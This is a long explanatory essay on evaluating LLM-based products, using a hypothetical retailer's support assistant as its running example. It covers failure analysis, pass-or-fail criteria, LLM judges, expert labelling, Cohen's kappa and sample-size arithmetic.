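Everyone who wrote the Nubank paper worked at the bank at the time, and Luo and Gao both work at Meta. Companies have an interest in reporting good results for their own frameworks, and one whose framework failed would probably not publish a paper about it. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. Such reports can still show that a framework is workable at scale, what it takes to run, and which problems appear only with real customers. The problems they report are more credible than the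 successes. Meta, for example, had nothing to gain from admitting to a year of uninformative verdicts.

Both companies built their frameworks largely from published techniques. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that corrects for agreement by chance. They improved the judges' instructions with GEPA, a method that uses a language model to analyze errors and rewrite the prompt. Luo and Gao claim no novelty for their individual techniques, and they cite EvalAssist among the earlier work on aligning judges with people. Academic work on evaluation therefore reaches products mostly as separate techniques that each team adapts to its own case.

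### Better frameworks or better habits

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Van der Maden and colleagues want other researchers to stop producing frameworks that practitioners will probably abandon, and to help teams make their existing practices more systematic. They see vibe checks and long conversations with experts as sensible responses to products whose quality is hard to put into numbers. These practices also resemble established methods in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Researchers in that field have done similar work before. Developers of early chatbots used to type in some phrases, retrain the model and hope that nothing had broken, and the researchers helped turn such habits into a systematic way of designing conversations. A team that starts from its own habits has little to learn before it begins, which removes one of the main obstacles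 to adoption.

This proposal's weakness is that a common practice may still be a bad one, and writing it down makes it repeatable but doesn't correct it. Van der Maden and colleagues relied on what 19 people said about their own work, and did not check whether the practices caught the failures that mattered. If the retailer's designers never think to check whether a promised refund arrived, they will miss the same failure every month, even if they record their impressions in a spreadsheet. The researchers also acknowledge that their outlook influenced their decision to treat some difficulties as fundamental rather than temporary.

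Measurement theorists, including Wallach and colleagues and Chehbouni and colleagues, think the problem starts earlier, when a team builds a measuring tool before deciding what it should measure. The retailer's support and marketing staff don't need to read code to debate what "resolved" means, such as whether it includes a correct refusal of a late return. Whether the judge's prompt detects the kind of resolution they agreed on is a separate question, mostly for engineers. When a team treats these as one question, the engineers tend to settle both, because only they can read the prompt.

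A clear definition also lets a team test the measurement. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity, several of which a product team could check with data it already has. For example, a measurement has predictive validity if it predicts something related that it does not itself include. Suppose the judge marks some customers' conversations as unresolved, but those customers contact support again no more often than others do. Either the definition or the judge is then wrong. A measurement has discriminant validity if it does not simply track something else. The retailer would be measuring politeness if the judge's verdicts almost exactly followed how polite the answers were.

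Practitioners can fairly reply that theorists have not shown that these frameworks are worth the effort. Wallach and colleagues illustrate theirs with examples but report no team that made better decisions by using it. They also caution that better measurements will not necessarily improve how people develop AI systems. Even with a perfectly valid resolution rate, the retailer would still not know what to change, a problem called the results-actionability gap.

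The theorists answer concerns about effort by saying that no team has to consult a social scientist, and that a team that already examines its assumptions has little extra to do. That seems right for writing the definition, which might take the retailer one meeting, but optimistic for checking all seven kinds of validity, at least in a small team.

Nahar and colleagues write that researchers, bloggers and vendors have proposed a great many tools and practices, but that how well these work in real settings is "not well-documented". Better evidence would help both those who want teams to change their habits and those who want teams to keep them. The survey by Nahar and colleagues can't settle which practices work, because it collected opinions. For each of a dozen practices, at most 3.3% of respondents had tried it and found it useless. With ratings that favourable, we can't tell which practices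 are effective and which are just comfortable. Still, a team with a release this month can't wait for a controlled comparison, and the models in it would be out of date by the time it appeared.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Van der Maden and colleagues want teams to turn their impressions into explicit constructs, and Wallach and colleagues expect teams to revise their definitions when they prove too costly or impractical to measure. They differ mainly on whether to start from a team's existing habits or from definitions, and a team can compare both approaches on its own data.

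Suppose the retailer's senior support staff carefully review 200 old conversations and find 40 failures. One colleague, who has not seen their verdicts, reads the same conversations using the team's usual informal approach and catches 20 of the failures. Another uses a written definition of "resolved" and catches 30, with no more false alarms. If both readers caught 16 of the same failures, the one using the definition caught 14 that the informal reader missed, and the informal reader caught 4 that the other missed. If the two approaches were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time. But with only one reader per approach, the difference could be due to the readers, so they should swap approaches on a new batch before the team draws a conclusion.

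## Choosing a method from the decision it must inform

A team can choose a method by first settling what it has to decide, then reading enough conversations to learn how the product fails, defining each failure, and asking which method could detect it. A team that begins with the available methods tends to pick whichever is quickest to start.

### Name the decision and the cost of being wrong

Product teams mostly use evaluation to decide whether to release a change or roll one back, which model to use, which faults to repair, and whether the product is getting worse. These decisions require different evidence. To decide whether to release its planned change, the retailer needs to compare two failure rates precisely enough to tell 16% from 20%. For a rollback decision, it needs speed more than precision, because a handful of promised refunds that never arrive is reason enough to roll back.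 To choose a model, it needs to rank the candidates on its own conversations and compare their prices and response times. To find faults, it needs a varied set of conversations and somebody to read them, but not a failure rate. To detect a decline, it needs to repeat the same measurement every week. Even if the measured failure rate is always a few points too high, it will still show a rise.

The harm from a mistake also depends on whether the team holds back a good change or releases a bad one. If the change works as hoped, holding it back leaves customers with 2,000 bad conversations a month that it would have prevented. Releasing a bad change could do less harm or far more. One software engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that evaluation "has to be proportional to what is at stake". Suppose the changed assistant gave an unjustified $40 refund in one conversation out of 200. That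 would come to 250 refunds and $10,000 a month, but a test of 200 conversations would have a 37% chance of containing none of them. The team needs a method that covers every conversation to catch this failure, whereas a small sample could be enough to check for a slightly cold tone.

A data scientist in the same study did this formally, using a safety engineering method called system-theoretic process analysis. He listed the things that must not happen, worked out the hazards, turned these into requirements and attached a test to each one. When a test failed, he knew which requirement the product had broken. The retailer's list might start with money paid out wrongly and customers misinformed about their legal rights.

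The team should also write down what it will do with each possible result before collecting any. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), a product blogger's review of the arguments about "evals" (tests of AI systems), suggests asking a team to name the last decision that an evaluation changed. If nobody can, the evaluation probably has no practical use. The retailer might decide to release the change if the failure rate is lower and no customer received an unjustified refund. If someone has already promised to release it whatever the result, the team doesn't need to run the evaluation for this decision.

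### Read conversations and group the failures

In *AI Evals* (2026), Husain describes a procedure for reading conversations that he teaches with the researcher Shreya Shankar. Someone who knows the customers reads at least 30 conversations and writes a plain note about anything that went wrong. The note describes the problem, such as "said the order had shipped but gave no tracking link", and leaves the cause for later. The reader records this problem even if the assistant can't look up tracking links, because the customer still doesn't have the link. When a conversation goes wrong in several places, the reader usually records only the first, since early errors cause later ones. The reader then groups similar notes and counts the notes in each group.

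After the reader has reviewed the first 30 conversations, a language model can search for more examples, which the reader accepts or rejects. Husain does not use the model before then because its guesses can bias the reader. When he tried a tool in which Claude helps build evaluations, Claude drafted an evaluator, showed him totals of its verdicts and asked whether he would have scored any case differently, but it had not shown him enough of the data to answer. The reader can stop when new conversations no longer add or change a group, and Husain suggests reviewing at least 100.

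Reading 100 conversations at five minutes each would take the retailer a little over eight hours. Suppose whoever reads them finds 20 failures. In seven, the assistant misstated the returns policy, and in five, it promised a refund that the payment system never recorded. Four customers got accurate answers that did not solve their problem. Two received doubtful statements about their rights over faulty goods, and two had to give their order number twice.

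These counts can guide what to look at first, but they are rough. If 7 of 100 randomly chosen conversations show a failure, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and a failure that affects 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. Husain recommends a diverse sample, for instance by sorting conversations into clusters and taking some from each. This finds more kinds of failure, but it overrepresents unusual conversations, so the counts no longer estimate how common each failure is. A team that wants both can read one random batch and one diverse batch, and keep the counts separate.

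Some groups of failures can be repaired without an evaluation. If the assistant asks for the order number twice because its prompt doesn't tell it not to, the team can add that instruction and see whether the problem disappears. Husain advises building automatic checks mainly for failures that persist after such repairs.

Reading the output first is useful mainly because it reveals failures that no ready-made metric would include. In *How I Designed & Implemented Evals for Product Talk's Interview Coach*, Torres describes a product that gives students feedback on practice customer interviews. She took notes on its output in an ordinary database tool and found errors everywhere. Two of the most common were that the coach suggested leading questions and overly general ones, habits her course was meant to correct.

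### Turn each group into a pass-or-fail criterion

"Wrong about returns" is too loose to grade against. A clearer criterion is "Every statement about returns agrees with the policy in force that day", which each conversation either meets or fails. Anthropic suggests testing such wording by asking whether two people who know the field would independently reach the same verdict. The teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed also made their own vague terms more specific. One team redefined "useful" as "saves money or improves quality".

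Husain prefers pass-or-fail verdicts to ratings from 1 to 5 because raters disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose the middle when they are unsure. He also argues that rating scales need larger samples, which is doubtful. If raters use a scale consistently, merging its five grades into two loses information, so a comparison needs more cases. The better argument is that a team can learn what went wrong from a failed criterion but can't tell what improved when the average rises from 3.2 to 3.7. Anthropic recommends partial credit, since an agent that understands the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is still better than one that fails at once. A team can keep that distinction by giving each part of the task its own pass-or-fail criterion.

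People change their minds about criteria as they grade outputs, so a list written at the start may need revising. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine practitioners who used language models in real products. They tried a tool called EvalGen on a task that involved extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria and has a language model write several candidate checks for each, either as code or as a judge's prompt. The user gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

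Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met unforeseen kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most items. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are.

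They conclude that nobody can fix all the criteria before seeing outputs, and they doubt that more time would help, because participants were adapting their standards to the outputs they saw. The study is too limited to establish this, since it observed nine people in one session on a task that was not their own. Some of the drift may have come from unfamiliarity with the task. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain why Torres changed her standard, since she had taught her subject for years. She had labelled by feel whether the coach asked for too many scene-setting questions, and when she had to write an explicit rule, she preferred the labels it produced to her own.

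Practitioners disagree about how much to write down in advance. Yan, in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, recommends defining success criteria before building a feature, as programmers do when they write tests first. Anthropic's reason for doing so is that two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases. Husain generally advises against it because nobody can foresee all the ways a language model will fail, but he makes an exception for specific rules such as "never mention competitors". That exception resolves most of the dispute. The retailer knows without reading any conversations that the assistant must not refund more than the customer paid, but it probably has to read some to learn how much customers resent giving their order number twice.

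Drift in the grading criteria can ruin a comparison between versions. Suppose the team grades the present assistant, then softens its criteria so that one in five of the failures would now pass, and then grades the new assistant. A 20% failure rate would fall to 16% even if the new assistant were no better. The team can avoid this by revising the criteria freely while it reads conversations, then fixing the wording before it compares versions. It should grade both versions' conversations in random order, without knowing which version produced each one, and regrade both if the wording changes again. It should also be suspicious of any revision that excuses what the model already does, unless the reason for the change would convince a customer.

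### Match each criterion to a method

With the criteria written, five questions lead to a method for each. The team asks them in order and stops at the first yes.

1. Can code decide it? Use a code-based check.
2. Can a careful reader decide it from the transcript and the right documents? Use an LLM judge, once the team has checked its verdicts against people's.
3. Does it take professional knowledge? Use expert review.
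4. Does only the user know? Ask the user.
5. Does it show only in what the user does later? Track that behaviour.

The order runs roughly from cheap and quick to expensive or slow. For the first three methods, Anthropic likewise advises using deterministic checks where possible, language models where necessary, and people sparingly for further validation. The table gives illustrative figures for the retailer, assuming an expert costs $36 an hour. It also includes two methods that the questions do not lead to: vibe checks, which are useful before there are any criteria, and A/B tests, which compare whole versions.

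| Method | Cost per verdict | Delay | Coverage | What it can detect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe check | A few minutes of a maker's time | Minutes | A dozen cases | Anything the maker notices | Misses cases the maker didn't think to try |
| Code-based check | Well under a cent | Seconds | Every conversation | Exact facts, such as amounts, formats and database records | Rejects a good answer in an unexpected form |
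| LLM judge | A few cents | Seconds to minutes | Every conversation, or a large sample | Meaning, in the transcript and the documents supplied | Makes the same mistake repeatedly, or changes its verdict between runs |
| Expert review | About $3 | Days | Tens or hundreds of conversations | Professional errors and unwritten exceptions | Tired reviewers; reviewers who disagree |
| Ratings and comments | Almost nothing | Minutes to days | Only customers who respond | Satisfaction, and problems nobody expected | Respondents differ from other customers |
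| Later behaviour | Almost nothing once the records are linked | A week for repeat contact | Every customer the retailer can identify | Whether the problem came back | Counts a customer who gave up as a success |
| A/B test | Little per conversation, but it takes thousands | Days to weeks | Live traffic | The effect of a change on a chosen outcome | Mistakes chance for an effect; gives no cause |

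Anthropic has two tables that cover similar topics. One compares code-based, model-based and human graders, and the other lists the pros and cons of six ways to learn how an agent performs. Both are consistent with the table above on the main points, for instance that code-based graders are cheap but brittle and that A/B tests are slow. However, Anthropic matches its six methods to stages of development, with automated tests before launch, monitoring after launch, and A/B tests once there is enough traffic. This helps with planning, but a team looking for a particular failure still has to work out which method could detect it.

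Anthropic's second table also groups code-based checks and LLM judges as automated evals and describes them as fully reproducible, while the first describes model-based graders as non-deterministic. A team choosing between code-based checks and LLM judges should treat them as separate methods. Anthropic's rows for reading transcripts and production monitoring have no counterpart here, because reading transcripts comes before the choice of method and production monitoring can apply most of these methods to live conversations.

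For the retailer, code can look up whether a refund is on record, but detecting that the assistant promised one is harder because it can phrase a promise in countless ways. An LLM judge could identify the promise, and code could then check for the payment. Alternatively, the team could let the assistant confirm refunds only through a fixed message that the payment system triggers. The test cases should include customers who are not owed a refund, or an assistant that refunded everybody would pass.

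"The answer matches the policy" is a good criterion for an LLM judge if the team gives the judge the policy in force at the time. Otherwise, the judge can only compare the answer with what it has learned about returns policies in general. Giving the judge less to read also helps. Torres got poor results when she asked a judge whether the coach's full response contained leading questions. It worked well when her code extracted the suggested questions and the judge considered each one separately. However, the code also extracted questions that the coach was praising, so some of the judge's reported failures were false.

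A lawyer should judge whether the assistant has misstated a customer's legal rights over a faulty coat. Paying one to read conversations every month would be expensive, so the retailer might have the lawyer approve a paragraph on those rights once, make the assistant insert it unchanged, and use code to check that it did. This follows the advice in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* (Husain, 2026) to make a product's output easy to verify before building evaluations for it. Output that is hard for the team to check is often hard for users to check too. If the assistant showed the relevant policy passage beside each answer, both the customer and the reviewer would have less to look up.

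A transcript can't show whether the customer's problem was solved, since the courier may never have collected the coat. The retailer can ask customers and count how many contact support again within a week. It needs both measures because many customers won't answer, and some who don't contact support again have given up.

Code can sometimes check a criterion that seems to require judgment, such as whether an interview question is too general. Torres knew that such questions tend to contain words like "typically" and "usually", so she wrote a check that searches for them. Steve reports that it had almost no false positives. In Torres's first run, one of its four flags was false, but four flags are too few to tell whether false positives are rare. The check would also miss "How do you get ready in the morning?", which is just as general. It was still a sensible place to start, because it took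 almost no effort and she could compare its results with her own labels.

Participants in the EvalGen study mostly wanted code to check formats, counts and required or forbidden phrases, and LLM judges to check criteria they called fuzzy. But code applies an ambiguous criterion just as strictly as a clear one. Two participants had a rule against hashtags in the extracted names. One wanted "#Nike" to become "Nike", while the other wanted the name left out. Both got a check for the hashtag character, which suited only the first. Grading more outputs could not have helped the second, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading of the rule.

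A check can also be so strict that it rejects correct answers. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several flaws, including a check that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the flaws were fixed and the model was given less restrictive software, it scored 95%. Reading a few of the conversations that a new check fails is a quick way to find such mistakes.

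### What human review alone would cost

A team that distrusts automatic methods might prefer to have people grade everything. For the retailer's decision, this would take a great deal of reading. Suppose the team adopts two common standards. If the versions are equally good, it accepts a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference (95% confidence). If the failure rate really has fallen from 20% to 16%, it wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power). The number of conversations it needs from each version is

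n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,440

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards. The middle term reflects how much each failure rate varies by chance between samples, and the last term is the square of the difference the team hopes to detect.

The two versions together require 2,880 conversations. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes one person 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, and costs $8,640. The assistant handles that many conversations in under two days, so there are enough to review.

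With a smaller sample of 200 conversations per version, the team would spend 33 hours reading and have only an 18% chance of detecting the improvement. That sample would be about right for detecting a change that halved the failure rate to 10%. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a fall from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 conversations per version.

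Running both versions on the same customer messages can reduce the work, because it removes the variation between customers. If the change fixed 6% of cases and broke another 2%, the team would need about 390 cases, or 65 hours of reading. This works only for questions that the assistant can answer in one reply, because in a longer conversation the stored messages soon stop matching the assistant's replies.

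At five cents each, an LLM judge could grade all 2,880 conversations for $144. Its mistakes would make the difference between the versions harder to detect, so the comparison would need more conversations, but a larger sample would still be affordable at that price. Expert hours are better spent finding new kinds of failure and checking the judge.

### When instinct and internal use are enough

Some people object that good teams skip all this, use their own product every day and release what feels right. Their favourite example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the start of Aakash's *How to Master AI Evals*, the interviewer tells Husain, "I heard Claude Code doesn't use evals". The claim was common enough that Lenny's Newsletter gave it its own segment in *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, an interview with Husain and Shankar.

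The claim is false of Claude Code today, though it has some basis in the product's history. By Anthropic's account, the team began by making quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It later added evaluations, first for narrow matters such as concision and then for harder ones such as over-engineering. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), two team members describe how they work now. New features go to Anthropic's staff first, and the team releases only those that enough people use and keep using. To check whether a new model or a prompt change has made the product worse, the team runs a suite of external tests and a larger internal one. It also turns complaints into tests, such as complaints from users who dislike being told to go to sleep. The team does not claim to be completely confident that a given prompt change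 is an improvement.

The Claude Code team therefore uses different methods for different decisions. It uses internal trials to learn whether people want a feature, and test suites to check whether a change has broken something. The trials measure continued use against a threshold that every engineer knows.

Other teams may find internal use less informative. Steve points out that people who build coding agents also use them, and that checking whether code works takes little effort. Doctors, by contrast, don't try out a clinical tool between patients. The retailer's engineers are in a similar position, because they seldom return a coat to their own employer and would know which questions to avoid. Their colleagues in customer support would make better testers.

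A more serious objection is that formal evaluation often changes nothing. Steve describes teams that ran test suites for a year and never acted on the results, and quotes Shankar's explanation that people who turn against evals have usually seen them done badly. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be used to dismiss any criticism. A team can test its own suite by reintroducing an old fault. For example, the retailer could put last year's returns policy back into a test copy of the assistant and run its evaluation. If the failure rate hardly changes, the evaluation isn't measuring what the team thinks it is.

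Nobody has shown in a controlled comparison that teams with formal evaluations build better products. Much of the public advice comes from people with something to sell. Husain and Shankar have taught their course to more than 5,000 people, and Torres, whose account is among the most detailed, took the course and offers readers a discount on it. Her results are encouraging but come from small samples. The coach suggested general questions in four of about 20 transcripts at first, and in one of 25 after she had worked on the problem. The case for formal evaluation therefore rests more on arithmetic than on these accounts, because the retailer's staff could not notice the difference between a 20% and a 16% failure rate however much they used the product.

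By the same arithmetic, light evaluation is enough when a change has a large effect. Anthropic notes that changes early in development tend to have large effects, so 20 to 50 test cases drawn from real failures are a good start. Suppose a faulty prompt raises the retailer's failure rate from 20% to 60%. If the team reads 20 conversations and stops the release when eight or more have failed, it will catch the faulty prompt 98% of the time and stop a harmless one only 3% of the time. At five minutes per conversation, the reading takes 100 minutes. Husain's minimum is even lighter. One expert spends 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. That is enough time for short answers, but the retailer's expert would get through only six conversations.

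Light evaluation is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, are quick to notice and are easy to reverse, and when the testers resemble the product's users. The retailer could release a new greeting after two support staff read 20 conversations that use it. A change that lets the assistant issue larger refunds needs code to check every payment from the first day, even if staff find no problems in 20 conversations.

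## Using expert review and making reference labels

Experts can spot errors in answers that would convince most other readers. Their verdicts become reference labels if a team reviews them carefully enough to use them for checking other verdicts. The retailer needs these labels before it can trust an LLM judge to decide whether the assistant states the returns policy correctly.

### What experts add to a score

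In specialised work, a small error can matter more than anything else in the output. An engineer who worked on a healthcare speech system told van der Maden and colleagues that one wrong word can "negate the rest of the entire clinical report". A lay reader would probably approve such a report because it reads fluently.

Experts also help decide what to score. Some of the teams in those interviews had experts help define the criteria, or look for questions that the system could not reasonably answer. For a retail application, interior designers took part in interviews and workshops before they scored its output.

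An expert's reasons are often more useful than the verdict. Husain suggests asking an expert to think aloud while reviewing a handful of conversations, which can teach a team a lot in an hour. Suppose the retailer's head of support fails an answer that quotes the returns policy correctly. She explains that the coat was a gift, and the shop refunds gifts as store credit. The team would not know from the verdict alone that the assistant should ask about gifts. Husain also warns against outsourcing this work, because outside labellers lack knowledge that nobody has written down.

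But expert time is hard to use well. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) describe how a US university built a chatbot to advise its instructors on teaching. One of the researchers joined the three developers for 12 weeks in 2025, observed 70.8 hours of work, and interviewed developers and teaching experts.

The developers first drafted evaluation criteria from online advice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who made the criteria more specific. One developer guessed that expert help could improve the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but nobody measured this. Some experts lost track of whether they were evaluating the chatbot or the criteria. They also couldn't see how a change in wording would alter the LLM judge's scores, so they made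 only minor edits.

Eighteen experts also wrote more than 130 example dialogues by replying to a simulated instructor. One expert could write only two or three at a time before the prompts became repetitive, and worried about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. Experts said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project, so a company should probably explain at the start how it will use their work.

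The experts whom the developers asked to rate the chatbot's responses had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. This was so tedious that the developers took over, confident that they now knew how the experts would judge. Szymanski and colleagues report no test of whether the developers were right. The study covers one team at one institution and ended before the chatbot's release, so it can't establish how common these problems are or whether the experts' criteria improved the product.

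### How to make the labels

Judging is easier for experts if they give one pass-or-fail verdict on one criterion. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal and tax information, collects expert labels. The steps below mostly follow that procedure, with some additions from Husain and from Luo and Gao.

1. **Choose the experts by speciality.** A cardiologist may not be competent to judge radiology. The retailer needs support staff who handle returns, and it should name a neutral colleague in advance to settle deadlocks.
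2. **Write the guideline.** It should define the criterion, give examples of passes and failures, and list the documents to consult. A language model can draft it and look for gaps, but a person should revise it.
3. **Label a trial batch blind.** Two people label the same conversations without seeing each other's verdicts or a model's. The batch should include many awkward cases, because these reveal gaps in the guideline.
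4. **Measure agreement** before anyone discusses the cases.
5. **Discuss only the disputed cases.** For each one, the labellers ask which part of the guideline caused the disagreement and what rule would settle the next such case.
6. **Revise the guideline** and relabel the cases it affects. Once the labellers apply it consistently, they label the full set in the same way.
7. **Freeze the labels** under a version number, together with the guideline and the returns policy they were based on.

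A model's verdicts can sway labellers considerably. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared the language model Llama's labels with the majority labels people gave the same texts. Llama's average F1 score was 0.44 when people labelled unaided and 0.79 when they saw its suggestions. Some of the suggestions may have corrected human mistakes, but a team that shows them to labellers can't tell how much of the agreement comes from labellers deferring to the model.

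Freezing the labels lets a team compare two judges, or two versions of one judge, against the same standard. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 45, an answer that says 30 changes from a pass to a failure. The team then needs a new version of the labels and should rerun any judge it wants to compare. Labels may need revising even if the policy stays the same. At Meta, Luo and Gao found that later disagreements led to changes in labels experts had already settled.

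### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two of the retailer's experts label 100 of the assistant's answers about returns:

| | Second expert passes | Second expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert passes** | 80 | 6 |
| **First expert fails** | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 answers, so their raw agreement is 88%. But most of the answers are good, so the two would have agreed on 86 even if the first expert had passed everything without reading it.

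To calculate Cohen's kappa, the team first works out how often the two experts would agree by chance if each kept their overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Each expert here passes 86% of answers and fails 14%, so chance agreement is

0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.50

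A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that researchers disagree on the threshold for a good kappa, and recommends reporting a confidence interval. With only 100 answers, the 95% interval here runs from about 0.25 to 0.75.

Rare failures lower kappa because they raise chance agreement and leave little room for the experts to exceed it. If the experts still agreed on 88 answers, with 44 passes and 44 failures, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. If they agreed on 87 passes and one failure instead, chance agreement would be about 87% and kappa would be only 0.08.

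Researchers call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality, although the raters' scores matched exactly 78.6% of the time. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was zero where one of two annotators gave every case the same verdict. That paper also reports Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one verdict dominates.

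AC1 can be misleadingly high for a team that is looking for failures. In the example with one shared failure, AC1 is 0.86, although the experts agreed on only one of the 13 answers that either of them failed. The low kappa is a useful warning here. The team can also check what share of the answers failed by one expert were also failed by the other. In the original table this is 8 out of 14, or 57%, which is too low to use either expert's verdicts as a reference without discussion.

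### Average the experts, keep their differences or let one decide

Some disagreements persist even with a shared guideline. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. In interviews, they described coherent but different priorities, such as safety, keeping the person engaged and respecting their culture. With only three raters, the study shows that such disagreement can happen, but not how common it is.

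Even one expert's judgement can be hard to reproduce. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model (8 billion parameters) predict the scores of nine experts on 438 business proposals. With no information about the experts, the model exactly matched 34% of one expert's scores but only 2% of another's.

The researchers then adjusted the model using each expert's professional background. Adding the expert's written criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts may have relied on knowledge they could not put into words. They also wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may not describe how they decided. A larger model might have used the criteria better. Accuracy averaged 36% for technical validity but 4% for innovativeness, so it seems lowest where the text alone isn't enough to decide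 a score. An expert's judgement of whether an answer matches a returns policy should be easier to predict.

About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, though none moved by more than one point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and the percentages could come from as few as eight, so this is weak evidence of how much experts change their minds. A team can measure this by having its experts occasionally relabel a few old cases.

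Researchers and practitioners disagree about what to do when experts differ. Some favor averaging or voting because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If three experts each get 10% of cases wrong, independently of one another, a majority vote gets only 2.8% wrong. But voting doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) started with two annotators per case and added up to four more when there was no clear majority. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses the median rating of three experts as its reference, but cautions against treating expert labels as ground truth because experts can reasonably disagree.

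Jafari and colleagues would rather keep experts' differences, because they see averaged labels as "arithmetic compromises" between professional philosophies. One of the retailer's experts might want the assistant to refuse a return that is two days late, while another wants it to offer store credit. Averaging their verdicts gives half a pass, which represents neither policy. If the team keeps both verdicts, a manager can see that the policy is unsettled. But the team still needs one answer before it can decide whether to release a change.

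Husain recommends that most small and medium-sized companies let one trusted expert, a "benevolent dictator", make the final decision, which is quick and gives the product a consistent standard. Husain also argues that a team that needs five experts to judge one interaction may have made its product too broad. But a single expert's blind spots become part of the standard, and the team may never notice them if nobody else labels the same cases. Chen and colleagues instead use the verdicts that experts reach after discussing their disagreements, and reject both majority votes and a single labeller.

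The best choice depends on why the experts disagree. A vote or a short discussion can correct a careless mistake, and a clearer guideline can resolve an ambiguity, but if the experts want different policies, someone with authority has to choose one. For the retailer, the head of support could make the final decision while a colleague labels a sample blind to catch mistakes. A team building a mental health product has more reason to keep every expert's verdict and to investigate any response that one of them considers dangerous.

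### How careful labels can still be wrong

Two reviewers can agree because they both miss the same fault. Luo and Gao warn that agreement can even fall as labels improve, when nearly everyone had been marking "no defect" and some reviewers start to notice defects. Suppose that in ten of 100 conversations, the assistant promises a refund that never arrives. Two reviewers who see only the transcripts pass all 100, so they agree perfectly. One of them then checks the payment records and finds eight of the failures. The labels are now better, but raw agreement has fallen to 92% and kappa is zero.

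To address this, Husain recommends showing reviewers what actually happened, such as the payment record, next to the conversation. The team can also mix in conversations with known faults, without telling the reviewers which they are. If both reviewers miss the same faults, they share a blind spot that no measure of agreement would reveal.

Vague guidelines cause errors too. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of guidelines from language-processing research that found 77% had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, including ambiguous definitions and missing instructions for unusual cases. Two reviewers who interpret "resolved" differently will disagree, which alerts the team to the problem. But if they share the wrong interpretation, they will agree on wrong labels, so someone who helped define the criterion should read a sample of the cases they agreed on.

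Tired reviewers may start to skim, and since most conversations are good, they usually pass the ones they skim. The retailer can keep sessions short, shuffle the conversations and compare the failure rate at the start of each session with the rate at the end. If reviewers fail 20% of conversations in the first half hour and 10% in the last, the team should have someone else relabel the later ones.

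## Building an LLM judge and checking it against people

The idea of using a language model as a judge goes back to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reports that they found leading models such as GPT-4 agreed with people about English chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also described judges that favoured answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a judge's accuracy still depends on the criterion, the evidence and the prompt, so a team can't rely on a published figure. The retailer has to measure its judge's accuracy against its own reference labels.

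### Writing the judge

A judge should grade one criterion at a time. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which judges' scores for separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, partly reflected each other. If the retailer asked a single judge about policy, tone and clarity, a warm, well-written answer might pass on policy even if it got the policy wrong. Using three judges on the 2,880 conversations in the comparison of versions would cost $432 instead of $144, still far less than the $8,640 for human review.

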